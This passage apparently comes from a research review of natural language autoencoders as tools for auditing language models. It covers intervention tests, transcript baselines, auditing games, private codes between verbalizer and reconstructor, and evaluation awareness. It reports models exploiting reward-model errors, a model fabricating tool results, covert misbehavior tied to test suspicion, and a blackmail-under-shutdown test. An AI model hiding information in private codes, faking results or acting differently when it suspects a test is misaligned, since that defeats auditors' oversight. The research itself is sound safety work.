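| The vector moves no more than it does for a paraphrase | The clause is unverified, though it may be true. |
| The vector moves, but the answer stays as cautious as before | This is some evidence against the claimed role, unless the test used the wrong layer or token. |
| The answer changes, but control vectors change it just as much | The result does not support the clause. |
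| The answer changes in an unexpected way that controls do not reproduce | The direction affects the answer, but the clause may misdescribe its role. |
| The answer becomes less cautious, and controls have little effect | The direction can affect caution as predicted. Whether the model suspected a test remains open. |

A failed test alone should not count as a refutation. On Opus 4.6, replacing the activation at the line break had no effect, although steering at the same token often changed the rhyme. Auditors would have more reason to reject a claim if several interventions failed in a setup that had detected similar states before.

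Automation would save human time, but the tests would still require many model runs. Vitenko's continue edit reduced doubt to 74.2%, compared with 94.1% for a random vector. If editing one clause had an effect that large, an auditor would need about 50 steered continuations and 50 controls for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect half as large would take roughly four times as many. Testing five claims at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require at least five million continuations, so auditors would have to choose which claims to test.

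## The case for judging explanations by what they add for an auditor

Testing every claim by intervention is impractical in a long audit, and a reconstruction score is weak evidence about any single claim. Some researchers therefore take the simpler approach of measuring whether people or AI agents do better work with the explanations than without them. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind set out this pragmatic view in December 2025, when it turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team proposed picking problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on tasks with known answers that stand in for those problems, and trying simple methods such as prompting first.

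For natural language autoencoders, this suggests an experiment comparing an auditor who has the explanations with one who doesn't. The experiment requires no theory of what an activation means, and its result reflects both the harm from false explanations and the benefit from true ones. A fair comparison has to account for what the auditor without explanations can learn by reading the transcript.

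### What a reader of the transcript already knows

In the warfarin example, the explanation correctly reports that the user is asking about two drugs, but an auditor who has read the message already knows this. A tool's value is therefore how much it improves on a transcript baseline, the result a reader gets from the text alone.

Denamganaï works out where such a gain can come from. The set A(h) contained the statements that an activation h settles. In the same way, let A_X be the statements that any evidence X settles, where X may be the transcript, an activation or both, and let A_input be those that the transcript alone settles. A reader who has both the transcript and an activation can do better than a transcript reader only on

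A_X \ A_input

which means the statements in the first set that are not in the second. "The user mentioned warfarin" is not one of them, but "the model suspects a safety test" might be. A reader who has the activation without the transcript may even do worse than the transcript reader, because the activation can lack details of the text.

The argument is about what can be established from the evidence, but real readers often work out less. An explanation might help a hurried auditor notice something that was already in the transcript. A baseline therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, and comparing a tool with a weak reader makes the tool look better.

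Earlier evaluations often had no such baseline. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reexamined two older ways of putting activations into words. Patchscopes, which needs no extra training, inserts an activation into a model while the model processes a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. Researchers had tested both on questions such as which currency a country uses. The target model reads about the country, and the verbalizer has to name the currency.

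Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the questions, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this copy answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as LIT, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, it answered 68% correctly, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. The verbalizer is a language model that can already name, for example, the currency of the United States, so to answer a question about that currency it only has to recover the country's name from the activations.

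To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, the researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people. When a person's country and tastes fitted the name, verbalizers could often guess them. When the researchers shuffled these facts among the people, accuracy fell, and the verbalizers' answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the target model had learned. When the names and facts were both made up, Patchscopes and LIT scored zero on every kind of question. In a larger version of this test, a simple probe averaged 25%, against 10% for guessing, while both verbalizers still scored zero. The activations therefore contained some information that the verbalizers failed to report.

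Natural language autoencoders came later and are trained differently, so these scores do not carry over to them. The worry about borrowed knowledge still applies because, as Denamganaï notes, the verbalizer begins with the same knowledge as the target model. If the verbalizer fills a gap with its own guess, the guess will often match what the target model knows, and nobody will notice.

Activations do sometimes help. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compared an oracle with a language model that had the same stretch of text. Both predicted neighboring tokens in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the oracle scored 0.38 for the next token and 0.45 for the previous one, while the language model scored 0.30 and 0.20. The same post also describes a test of whether an oracle could reveal facts that Chinese models lie about,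 but the oracle came from one of those models and already knew the facts, which spoiled the test.

### Finding a hidden objective

The best evidence that autoencoders are useful comes from an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden flaw and auditors try to discover it. The model Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used came from an earlier game and had been trained to exploit errors in the scoring systems that guide a model's training. An AI agent with an autoencoder found the root cause of the misbehavior in about 12 to 15% of its attempts, four to five times as often as the baseline agents. The agent had no access to the data that produced the flaw, and the researchers did not train the autoencoder on it.

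The lack of training data matters because, as Denamganaï recounts, searching the data was a strong method in the original game. An auditor with the training data can find this particular flaw with a keyword search, so the autoencoder is most valuable to someone who receives a finished model without records of its training. Even in that setting, the agent failed at least 85% of the time.

An implanted flaw may also be unusually easy to spot. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that narrow training tends to leave unusual content in a model's activations. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can look at the activations at the start of its reply and pick out any concept that the conversation doesn't contain. This may reveal the secret word when it can't be determined from the transcript.

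An auditor can also find such facts by questioning the model. Denamganaï cites a benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, where well-organized tools that used only prompts and outputs beat tools that read activations, including oracles. Skillful questioning gives an auditor more than one transcript, so a single transcript can be too weak a baseline.

### Clues that a weaker reader misses

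Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a model represents but does not report when asked. They chose an author's age group and native language, and the period when a book was written. All three help predict the next word, so training on next-word prediction favors representing them, but training as an assistant probably gives a model little practice in stating them.

The researchers removed documents that gave away the answer, then asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 different wordings. The model had either the document or only explanations of its own activations at four to eight random points in it. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately with the explanations, so for this reader they were more useful than the text itself.

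Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate when given only the documents. The clues were in the text, but Qwen3-8B had failed to use them. An auditor with access to a strong model therefore has much less to gain from explanations of a weak one. The result is more relevant to audits of the strongest models, because the auditor has no better model to read the documents, but Bazzani and Mossing would need other facts to test it on those models.

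The experiment also doesn't show whether the target model or the verbalizer inferred the period. The verbalizer had learned what to mention from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It may have found only a style of writing in the activation and inferred the period from that, much as Chalnev worried that a verbalizer might complete arithmetic the target model had left unfinished.

Another of their tests used transcripts in which a tool failed and Qwen3-8B made up the results without admitting it. Explanations of these passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". A judge model found similar signs in only about 1% of honest transcripts. A careful reader of the transcript could see that the tool had failed, but the explanation might add that the model represented the result as fake, which would help distinguish deceit from confusion. Scores varied so much between training runs, though,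 that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare autoencoders.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues made the most thorough comparison with a transcript baseline. Three of the four had also worked on the paper that introduced natural language autoencoders. The team started from the idea that a good explanation of a behavior should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

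Claude Opus 4.6 looked for odd behavior in models' responses to prompts taken mostly from real chatbot conversations, with 30 responses to each prompt. It then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short function, randomNum(max, min), and described randomNum(10, 2) as returning values from 2 to 9, although the true range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

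The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult a tool up to five times. When the tool was the autoencoder, each request returned explanations for up to 32 tokens.

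The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, including results with two other models as the predictor.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
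| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers also tried a second target model, more requests per claim and better prompts, but found no gain.

The explanations usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior, but not the connection between them. Among 479 claims whose edit had an effect, a judge found only three for which an explanation stated the cause outright. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of these claims, and for 30% of claims whose edit had no effect. The hints alone predicted whether an edit had an effect with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

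The explanations helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. Gemma once wrongly described a fragment of decompiled code (source code reconstructed from a compiled program) as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations. The explanations repeated this idea and never mentioned decompilers. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the fragment by itself. In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had not asked for, because it had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the explanations often mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter. Without the explanations, it had leaned toward the right answer.

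The test favors the transcript, because every behavior in it has a cause that someone can remove by editing the prompt, which makes the cause visible in the transcript. Auditors need a tool more when no such edit exists, for example when they want to know whether an unspoken suspicion of a test changed the model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but they consider failure on the checkable cases a bad sign for the cases that can't be checked. Nobody knows the highest achievable score either, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

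An activation may also contain little evidence about these claims for the tools to find, because it comes from one run of the model and the claims concern what would happen in a different run. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this as one reason scores on their test of misleading hints stopped improving early in training.

A defender of autoencoders could reply that autoencoders are meant to suggest hypotheses, and that other methods should decide among them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used explanations to find the cause of a behavior in four case studies. Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior, but not its cause, to two Claude models that predated the case studies, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the first three guesses included the cause in at least 60% of attempts. For the English message that received a Russian answer, Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty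 training data as its first guess in nine of ten attempts.

The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. Also, a model can guess the cause of a behavior only after someone has noticed the behavior. An autoencoder can flag strange passages in transcripts that look normal, but this experiment did not test that use.

### Calculations that the model does not write down

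Mental arithmetic should suit autoencoders better, because the transcript contains a question and an answer with no reasoning in between. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, gave three open models about 900 competition problems for school students and told them to answer immediately. They then generated explanations of the activation at the last token before the answer. They concluded that the explanations revealed the models' reasoning "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

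The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B on the 123 easiest problems, of which it solved 45.

| What the explanation contained | Before correct answers | Before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, at least in passing | 84% | 47% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% |

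The verbalizer could have produced such hints without finding any reasoning in the activation, so the figures for correct answers may be less encouraging than they look. If the verbalizer can recover the problem and the answer, it can make up a method that connects them, and this is easier when the answer is right. Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation explanations from the problem statements alone. The best of ten imitations let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as well as the real explanation did, although a single imitation usually did worse.

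They also varied the price of a can of soup in one problem and reconstructed the activation for each version. For all three autoencoders, the reconstructions were less accurate than guessing the average activation across the versions, so the FVE was below 0. Gemma's explanations did change with the price, but the reconstruction error was larger than the differences in activation that the price caused. A low reconstruction error therefore isn't evidence that these explanations track the details of a calculation.

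In the best example of an explained mistake, the explanation mentioned a search for the smallest Carmichael number, a kind of composite number that can be mistaken for a prime. This matched Gemma's wrong answer, but Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without the explanation. Steering with an edited explanation corrected Gemma's answer, though a similar vector from an unrelated problem also corrected it 17% of the time.

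The same objection applies to Bazzani and Mossing's math test. The judge is given the problem, the model's answer and the explanation, and decides whether the explanation names a plausible method. A verbalizer that recovered the problem and guessed a sensible method would pass, regardless of the method the target model used.

### Whether models explain themselves best

An autoencoder uses a copy of the target model as its verbalizer, assuming that a copy is well suited to reading the activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several models to explain the same target.

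In one task, an explainer received a vector from Llama-3.1-8B and described which inputs activate it. A simulator then predicted the vector's activity from the description, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. On whole activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 when it explained itself, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.21. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.13, which rose to 0.34 when the researchers first trained a map from the 8B model's activations to its own. Much of the 8B model's advantage therefore seems to come from handling vectors in a familiar format.

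In another task, explainers predicted how the target's output would change after researchers replaced an activation. Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64% of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 54% of the time. When Llama was the target, Llama was right 49% of the time and Qwen was right 42% of the time.

The pattern was weaker for predictions about the prompt. When predicting how Llama's answers would change without a hint, Qwen was right 33% of the time and Llama only 18%. Karvonen and colleagues, who used more varied edits, found that models had no advantage in explaining themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about one of the two, and the other model did just as well. They suggest that the effect may be fragile or may appear only with more training data.

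This supports using a copy of the target model to read activations, but it is not evidence that the copy reports accurately. Using a copy also makes borrowed knowledge harder to detect.

### Training for what auditors need

If explanations are meant to help an auditor, the reconstruction score is an unreliable guide to when training should stop. In Bazzani and Mossing's training runs, some auditing scores fell while reconstruction kept improving.

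A verbalizer can also raise its reconstruction score by copying the source text. One variant, which received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, produced explanations containing an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Its FVE was about 0.8. The copying did not clearly hurt its scores on the auditing tests, but an auditor who already has the transcript learns nothing new from a quotation.

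The short final phase in which Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims was a more direct attempt to serve auditors. Its judge model read the text before the activation, along with four short continuations that the researchers had sampled. The continuations allowed it to check statements about what the model expected to come next. It gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9, and the verbalizer's reward became

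reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² + β · (s − 5)/4

with β = 0.0213. A perfect score of 9 adds 0.0213 to the reward, a score of 5 leaves it unchanged, and a score of 1 subtracts 0.0213.

Using such a reward throughout training made the explanations vague. For the Korean-language event at Cornell, the version trained this way described an academic event about Korean language or culture, probably at a university, instead of naming the wrong universities. That description is true but would fit many other texts. The loss of detail in the final phase was small because the phase was short and the judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements.

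The other side effect may matter more to auditors. To test whether explanations reveal what is in a model's state, Bazzani and Mossing added a concept's vector to the activations while the model read an unrelated text. After the final phase, explanations mentioned the added concept less often. This may be because the judge has access only to text, so a verbalizer that learns to write what the text supports may also learn to leave out what it does not contain.

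The judge's instructions may have contributed. They exempt claims about the model's inner state, but they also give the lowest score to explanations that are "mostly invented, wrong, or uncheckable", which could penalize an explanation that is mainly about the inner state. The reward thus improves accuracy on claims an auditor can already check against the transcript, possibly at the expense of claims that could be checked only against the activation.

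### Whether usefulness can stand in for truth

Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional highlighting system improves its users' decisions although the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. The results from Karvonen and colleagues contain a real example of how this could happen. With the autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted "no effect" more often. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did have an effect, and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. If a share q of all edits has an effect, the overall change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

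−10q + 7(1 − q) = 7 − 17q

In the experiment, q was about 0.53, so accuracy fell by about 2 points. If only one edit in ten had an effect, the same explanations would have raised accuracy by about 5 points. The tool would have looked useful, although a predictor could get a similar benefit by predicting "no effect" more often. A measured gain therefore depends on the mix of cases in the test and can appear even if the explanations contain nothing true about the model.

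A tool can also be useful because its errors are cheap. Suppose that an explanation gives an auditor a lead, that checking the lead takes c hours, and that finding a real flaw is worth V hours of work. If a share p of the leads is right, following them pays off when

p · V > c

With c = 1 and V = 100, this holds when more than 1% of the leads are right. The agent in the auditing game may have benefited in this way, since it could examine the model further before answering. Its success rate is good evidence that the explanations contained valuable leads, but not that a typical sentence in them was true. Denamganaï found that a true account of an activation barely outscored close copies with one false claim.

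Conversely, a true explanation may be useless because it repeats the transcript. So an auditing score can help a company decide whether to pay for a tool, but an auditor who wants to report that a model suspected a test needs evidence for that claim. The calculation above assumes that someone can check each lead. If nobody can, a lead's value depends on how likely it is to be right, and a success rate from games with known answers does not measure that.

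## Where the readable wording comes from, and whether it can hide a private code

Auditors read an explanation's words in their ordinary sense. But reconstruction would work just as well if the verbalizer and reconstructor consistently used some words with other meanings. Studies of such private codes seem to conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in autoencoders for Claude models, and Denamganaï found little in one for Qwen2.5-7B. But in Dingeto's synthetic experiments, a code developed in every standard training run.

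### Copying the text

A verbalizer could pass the round trip without describing the activation. As Chalnev noted, it could do this by repeating the original text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* calls this text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to tools that put activations into words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their verbalizers cannot always copy the whole text, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and many training texts are longer. This limit is only partly reassuring, since the last few tokens matter most. In a quick experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor that received the exact last 64 tokens of a text reached an FVE of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for a finished autoencoder on the same model.

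The obstacle seems to be that the verbalizer cannot recover those tokens. In the same experiment, the researcher warm-started a verbalizer on quotations instead of summaries. It quoted badly, and the round trip scored only 0.19. Reconstruction training then raised the score to 0.67, but the verbalizer still didn't quote the text. It wrote imitations that often had the right subject or tone and the right last token. For a text about paleo recipes, it wrote about a paleo cookbook and ended correctly on "macaron".

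Dingeto gave both explanations and the original text to a released reconstructor. The explanations scored 0.84 and the text 0.27, which suggests that explanations do more than restate the input. But this reconstructor was trained on explanations, not ordinary text. Dingeto thinks this difference in training accounts for only part of the gap, but the 0.81 from a reconstructor trained on quotations suggests that it could be a large part.

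Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that explanations sometimes copy whole sentences. They suggest that describing the model's processing may use the limited space better than copying does, but accept that longer training could make copying dominant.

### What the style penalty prevents

The other way to pass the round-trip check is for the verbalizer to write text whose plain meaning is empty or false, which the reconstructor could learn to decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the warm start after some early runs turned to garbled text. They expect that enough further training would probably produce a code even with the warm start, although they have not seen this happen.

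A rough calculation shows which codes the style penalty discourages. Take the weight of 0.01 that Bazzani and Mossing used, and suppose that a verbalizer always writes 150 tokens to which its warm-start version gave a probability of one in 1,000 each. The penalty is

0.01 × 150 × log 1,000 ≈ 10.4

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is never more than 4, so no improvement in reconstruction could make up for this. But suppose the warm-start verbalizer was merely guessing between two names, with even odds. Always choosing the one that a code requires costs

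0.01 × log 2 ≈ 0.007

A code that reduced the squared error by more than 0.007 would therefore gain more reward than it lost to the penalty. Training algorithms such as GRPO rescale rewards, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, the penalty strongly discourages gibberish but only weakly discourages a code carried by details that the verbalizer would otherwise have made up.

### The warm-start prompt

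The wording of explanations comes from the warm-start prompt, which asks Claude what a language model must be "thinking about" where a text snippet ends. Claude must list four or five features, the last of which describes the very end of the text. The prompt also suggests things to look for, such as an unclosed parenthesis, a promised list item that is still missing, or the conventions of a medical case history.

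In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an account of arrests at the Korean court in 1519 breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude noted the formal historical style, predicted an account of the next day's cabinet meeting, and pointed out that the name "Joseon" had to be completed. These are sensible guesses from the text. When a finished verbalizer describes what a model predicts will come next, it uses a form of description it learned from such guesses.

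Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose this prompt to bring the verbalizer close to its eventual task, and they acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary documents instead of conversations, because a document has no assistant whose motives Claude might speculate about. They did not study carefully whether this helped. The summaries' style of short paragraphs under bold headings persists throughout training.

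### Warm starts on irrelevant and false statements

Other researchers tested how much the warm start matters by training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and changing only the summaries Claude wrote. In one version, every summary ended with a sentence saying Carthage must be destroyed, an opinion Qwen almost certainly does not hold. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, but fewer than 100 steps of reconstruction training removed it completely. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned Carthage.

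The researchers suggest that this happened because explanations were limited to 150 tokens. A remark that contains no information about the activation uses tokens that could improve the reconstruction.

False statements about the text itself were much harder to remove. In the third version, the researchers told Claude to identify the important features and then write related nonsense in which every statement was false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. When training was finished, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts and could give partial credit. "Plausible" in this experiment means true of the text, not convincing to a reader.

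| Measure | Ordinary summaries | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor read Claude's own texts, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the full round trip, after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible. Reconstruction training made its output slightly more truthful, but made the ordinary autoencoder's output less truthful.

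The researchers avoid calling the statements false, because nobody knows exactly what the model was computing, and a statement that is wrong about the text could in principle be right about the computation. They tested only one small, fairly old model with limited training data, and conclude that the results would cast doubt on the method's usefulness if they hold at larger scale. They note that the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. Its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

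It is also unclear whether the false statements worked as a code, because a few true fragments may have carried most of the information. Claude usually quoted the last word of a text correctly even when told to make everything up, and the trained verbalizer did something similar. For a text on strength training that broke off at "exer", it invented a book about exercise but reported the fragment correctly.

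*Some observations about NLA explanations* suggests that the final paragraph of an explanation matters most because it describes the last token. Deleting that paragraph badly damaged reconstruction, while deleting the other two had little effect. An autoencoder warm-started only on final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small length penalty made explanations 28% shorter without lowering FVE. The verbalizer may therefore write some of the readable text mainly because the warm start taught it to.

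The other possibility is that Claude's inventions followed a pattern. "Portuguese fishing villages" is wrong, but Claude might tend to invent that kind of origin for traditional crafts and a different kind of falsehood for software manuals. A reconstructor could learn the pattern and infer the subject from the falsehood. This would be a private code, but the experiment does not distinguish it from the simpler explanation.

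### Rewording the explanations

If an explanation carries information through its plain meaning, rewording it should do little harm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. Each change lowered FVE only slightly. The drop did not grow during training, though it probably would have if a code had been developing in the wording.

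Two other changes did lower FVE substantially. One condensed each explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not count this as clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove information. Two contradictory claims cannot both be true, so the second result may mean that some of the information that helped the reconstructor came from false claims. A false claim that is close to the truth can help the reconstructor without a code.

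Denamganaï expected to find a private code and ran a similar test on the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Another model rewrote explanations of 60 conversations without changing their meaning. If z is the original explanation, z′ the rewritten one and z_other an explanation of a different conversation, the damage is

damage = angle between R(z) and R(z′) / angle between R(z) and R(z_other)

where R is the reconstructor. A damage of 0 means that the rewrite changed nothing, and 1 means that it moved the vector as far as an explanation of something else would. The median was 0.021, or 2.1% of the distance to another explanation. The rewritten explanations also picked out the right activation from a set of 40 as often as the originals did, 91.7% of the time.

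Shuffling the words caused a 15.2% drop, about seven times as large. Denamganaï infers that any convention the two models share depends more on word order than on word choice. But ordinary English also depends on word order, so a reader with no private code would lose information too. Dingeto found the same pattern in a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, measured with the rescaled cosine. Explanations kept 89% of their score when paraphrased, 83% when words were replaced with synonyms, and 37% when the words were shuffled.

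Denamganaï's result has some exceptions. About 5% of the rewrites did more than 25% damage, although a judge model had confirmed that their meaning was unchanged, and a reader can't tell from the text which ones these are. Rewrites by the other model also did 7.3 percentage points more damage (p = 0.041) than replacing the same share of words with the verbalizer's own alternatives, which suggests a small preference for the verbalizer's vocabulary. The other model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the test could miss conventions that Qwen models share.

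### Codes in synthetic stories

Dingeto looked for codes in a setting where the truth of every claim was known. A program generated short stories from a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Small target models learned to predict these stories, and an autoencoder explained an activation from the middle of each one. The name, place and object came before that point, but the activation could not contain the activity or ending because they came after it.

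The autoencoder's warm start used correct descriptions of whole stories, and further training rewarded reconstruction. After that, the verbalizer filled in all five blanks confidently, and the rescaled score was between 0.71 and 0.86 in every run. Dingeto then changed one word at a time to see whether the reconstruction depended on it. The table shows one story whose explanation scored 0.94.

| Blank | Word in the story | Word in the explanation | Drop in score when the word changes |
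|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Four of the five words are false. The reconstruction depends on three of those four, and hardly at all on the true word. "Paint" has the largest effect, although it describes something the target model had not yet read. It therefore cannot be an inaccurate report of that event, so the verbalizer must be using the blank to convey something else. With eight possible activities, the choice of word can carry up to three bits of information about the activation.

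To test whether such words had a private meaning, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that never received this verbalizer's explanations. If "market" helped because of its ordinary meaning, it should have helped the second reconstructor too. In the blanks with codes, reconstruction depended on the stated word in 53 to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in 8 to 23% with the second. The overall score also fell by 0.17 to 0.38.

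True words still helped the second reconstructor, which they would not have done if it were simply worse. The result was nearly the same when it learned from descriptions with different sentence structures. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, three of which used stories and two a similar template about a marketplace.

### Why both sets of results can be right

Rewording tests are designed to detect codes that depend on exact wording, but the code in Dingeto's stories lay in their content. If "market" stands for some other property of the story, a faithful paraphrase might use "bazaar" and a French translation would use "marché". Both keep the false claim, so a reconstructor that responds to the idea of a market could still decode it. Similarly, if a verbalizer consistently swapped "mother" and "grandmother", a rewording test would detect the swap only if it were tied to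 those exact words.

The released autoencoders also leave less room for codes of this kind. A code works only if the reconstruction depends on false wording, and Dingeto's claim-flipping audit of the released Qwen autoencoder detected dependence on only about 2% of specific claims, whether true or false. The autoencoder's score came mostly from the general subject, which a free-form explanation expresses in several ways. In the synthetic stories, the verbalizer chose only five words, so each could matter a great deal. However, the audit changed one claim at a time, so it could miss a code spread thinly over a whole explanation.

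Codes may not be limited to invented stories. Dingeto also trained a template-based autoencoder for Pythia-160M, a very small language model trained on ordinary text. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words the verbalizer named, but only 6% of the words occurred in the relevant stretch of text. This looks like a code, but the measurement used the autoencoder's own reconstructor, so it doesn't show that the wording was private to the verbalizer and reconstructor.

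The most direct way to settle whether a released autoencoder uses a private code would be to score its explanations with an independent reconstructor. A copy of the original reconstructor saved right after the warm start might serve as an easy first test, because it has learned only from Claude's summaries. If false details improved the finished reconstructor's output but not this copy's, that would be evidence of a code that rewording tests had missed.

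### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's proposed remedy leaves the verbalizer and reconstructor alone and changes the target model. The method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors to the target model during training. Each reads the activation and predicts a chosen fact, such as whether a certain word occurred recently. The target model's weights and the predictors are trained together to minimize

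language-modeling loss + w · prediction loss

where w sets how much the added task counts. The correct answers come from the text, so the predictors cannot improve their score by inventing a convention. Dingeto then discards the predictors and checks the result with newly trained probes.

Training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, an apparently simpler remedy, failed because it removed the information that the verbalizer had been describing incorrectly.

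RECAP worked almost perfectly in the synthetic stories. New probes read the chosen facts correctly every time, and the language-modeling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). New autoencoders for these models produced the correct facts in nearly every case, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. In the explanation of Mia's story, she was now in the forest with a compass. In a test with one random seed, choosing only one of the blanks prevented codes in all of them. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the other blanks and doesn't know why they didn't.

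The results on Pythia-160M were more mixed. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to keep track of which had occurred recently.

| Measure on Pythia-160M | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| How well a new probe detects the chosen words (AUROC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words named by a new verbalizer that had really occurred | 0–6% | 44–46% |
| Words named by a new verbalizer on which the reconstruction depends | 48% | 78% |

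The average increase in next-token loss was 0.010 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 1% and was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by about 13 to 18%.

The verbalizer became much more truthful, but the reconstruction still depended on many false words. Neither larger reconstructors nor direct rewards for truth solved this problem. When a probe reported as many of the words that had occurred as the verbalizer did, its precision was about 80%, compared with 44 to 63% for the verbalizer. Dingeto therefore recommends using probes to check what the verbalizer writes. A probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time on the RECAP model, compared with 82% on the ordinary one, and it still worked well on explanations edited to raise their reconstruction score.

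The method requires the cooperation of whoever trains the target model, because an auditor who receives a finished model cannot add this property without training it further. When Dingeto continued training without the predictors, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Applying them at every tenth step preserved most of it.

RECAP also helps only with facts that someone has chosen in advance. For words outside the chosen list, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. RECAP therefore loses a main advantage of natural language autoencoders, which can bring up things nobody thought to ask about, such as the belief that a user was Russian. A fact that a probe can read may still play no part in the model's behavior. When Dingeto intervened on the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's output barely changed.

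## Claims about beliefs and intentions that no record can settle

Researchers can train a probe to detect whether an activation records that a story mentioned a forest, because they can get the right answer from the story. They have no text to check for whether a model believes it is being tested. Auditors care about this belief because they rely on models to behave in tests as they would in real use. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that covert misbehavior became more common when they removed suspicions of a test from models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such suspicions.

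One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning in its reasoning that the scenario might be staged. But explanations of its activations contained phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The model may have suspected nothing, or it may have had a suspicion it left out of the transcript. Asking it afterwards would not show which is true because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, it might work out an answer only once asked, or it could lie.

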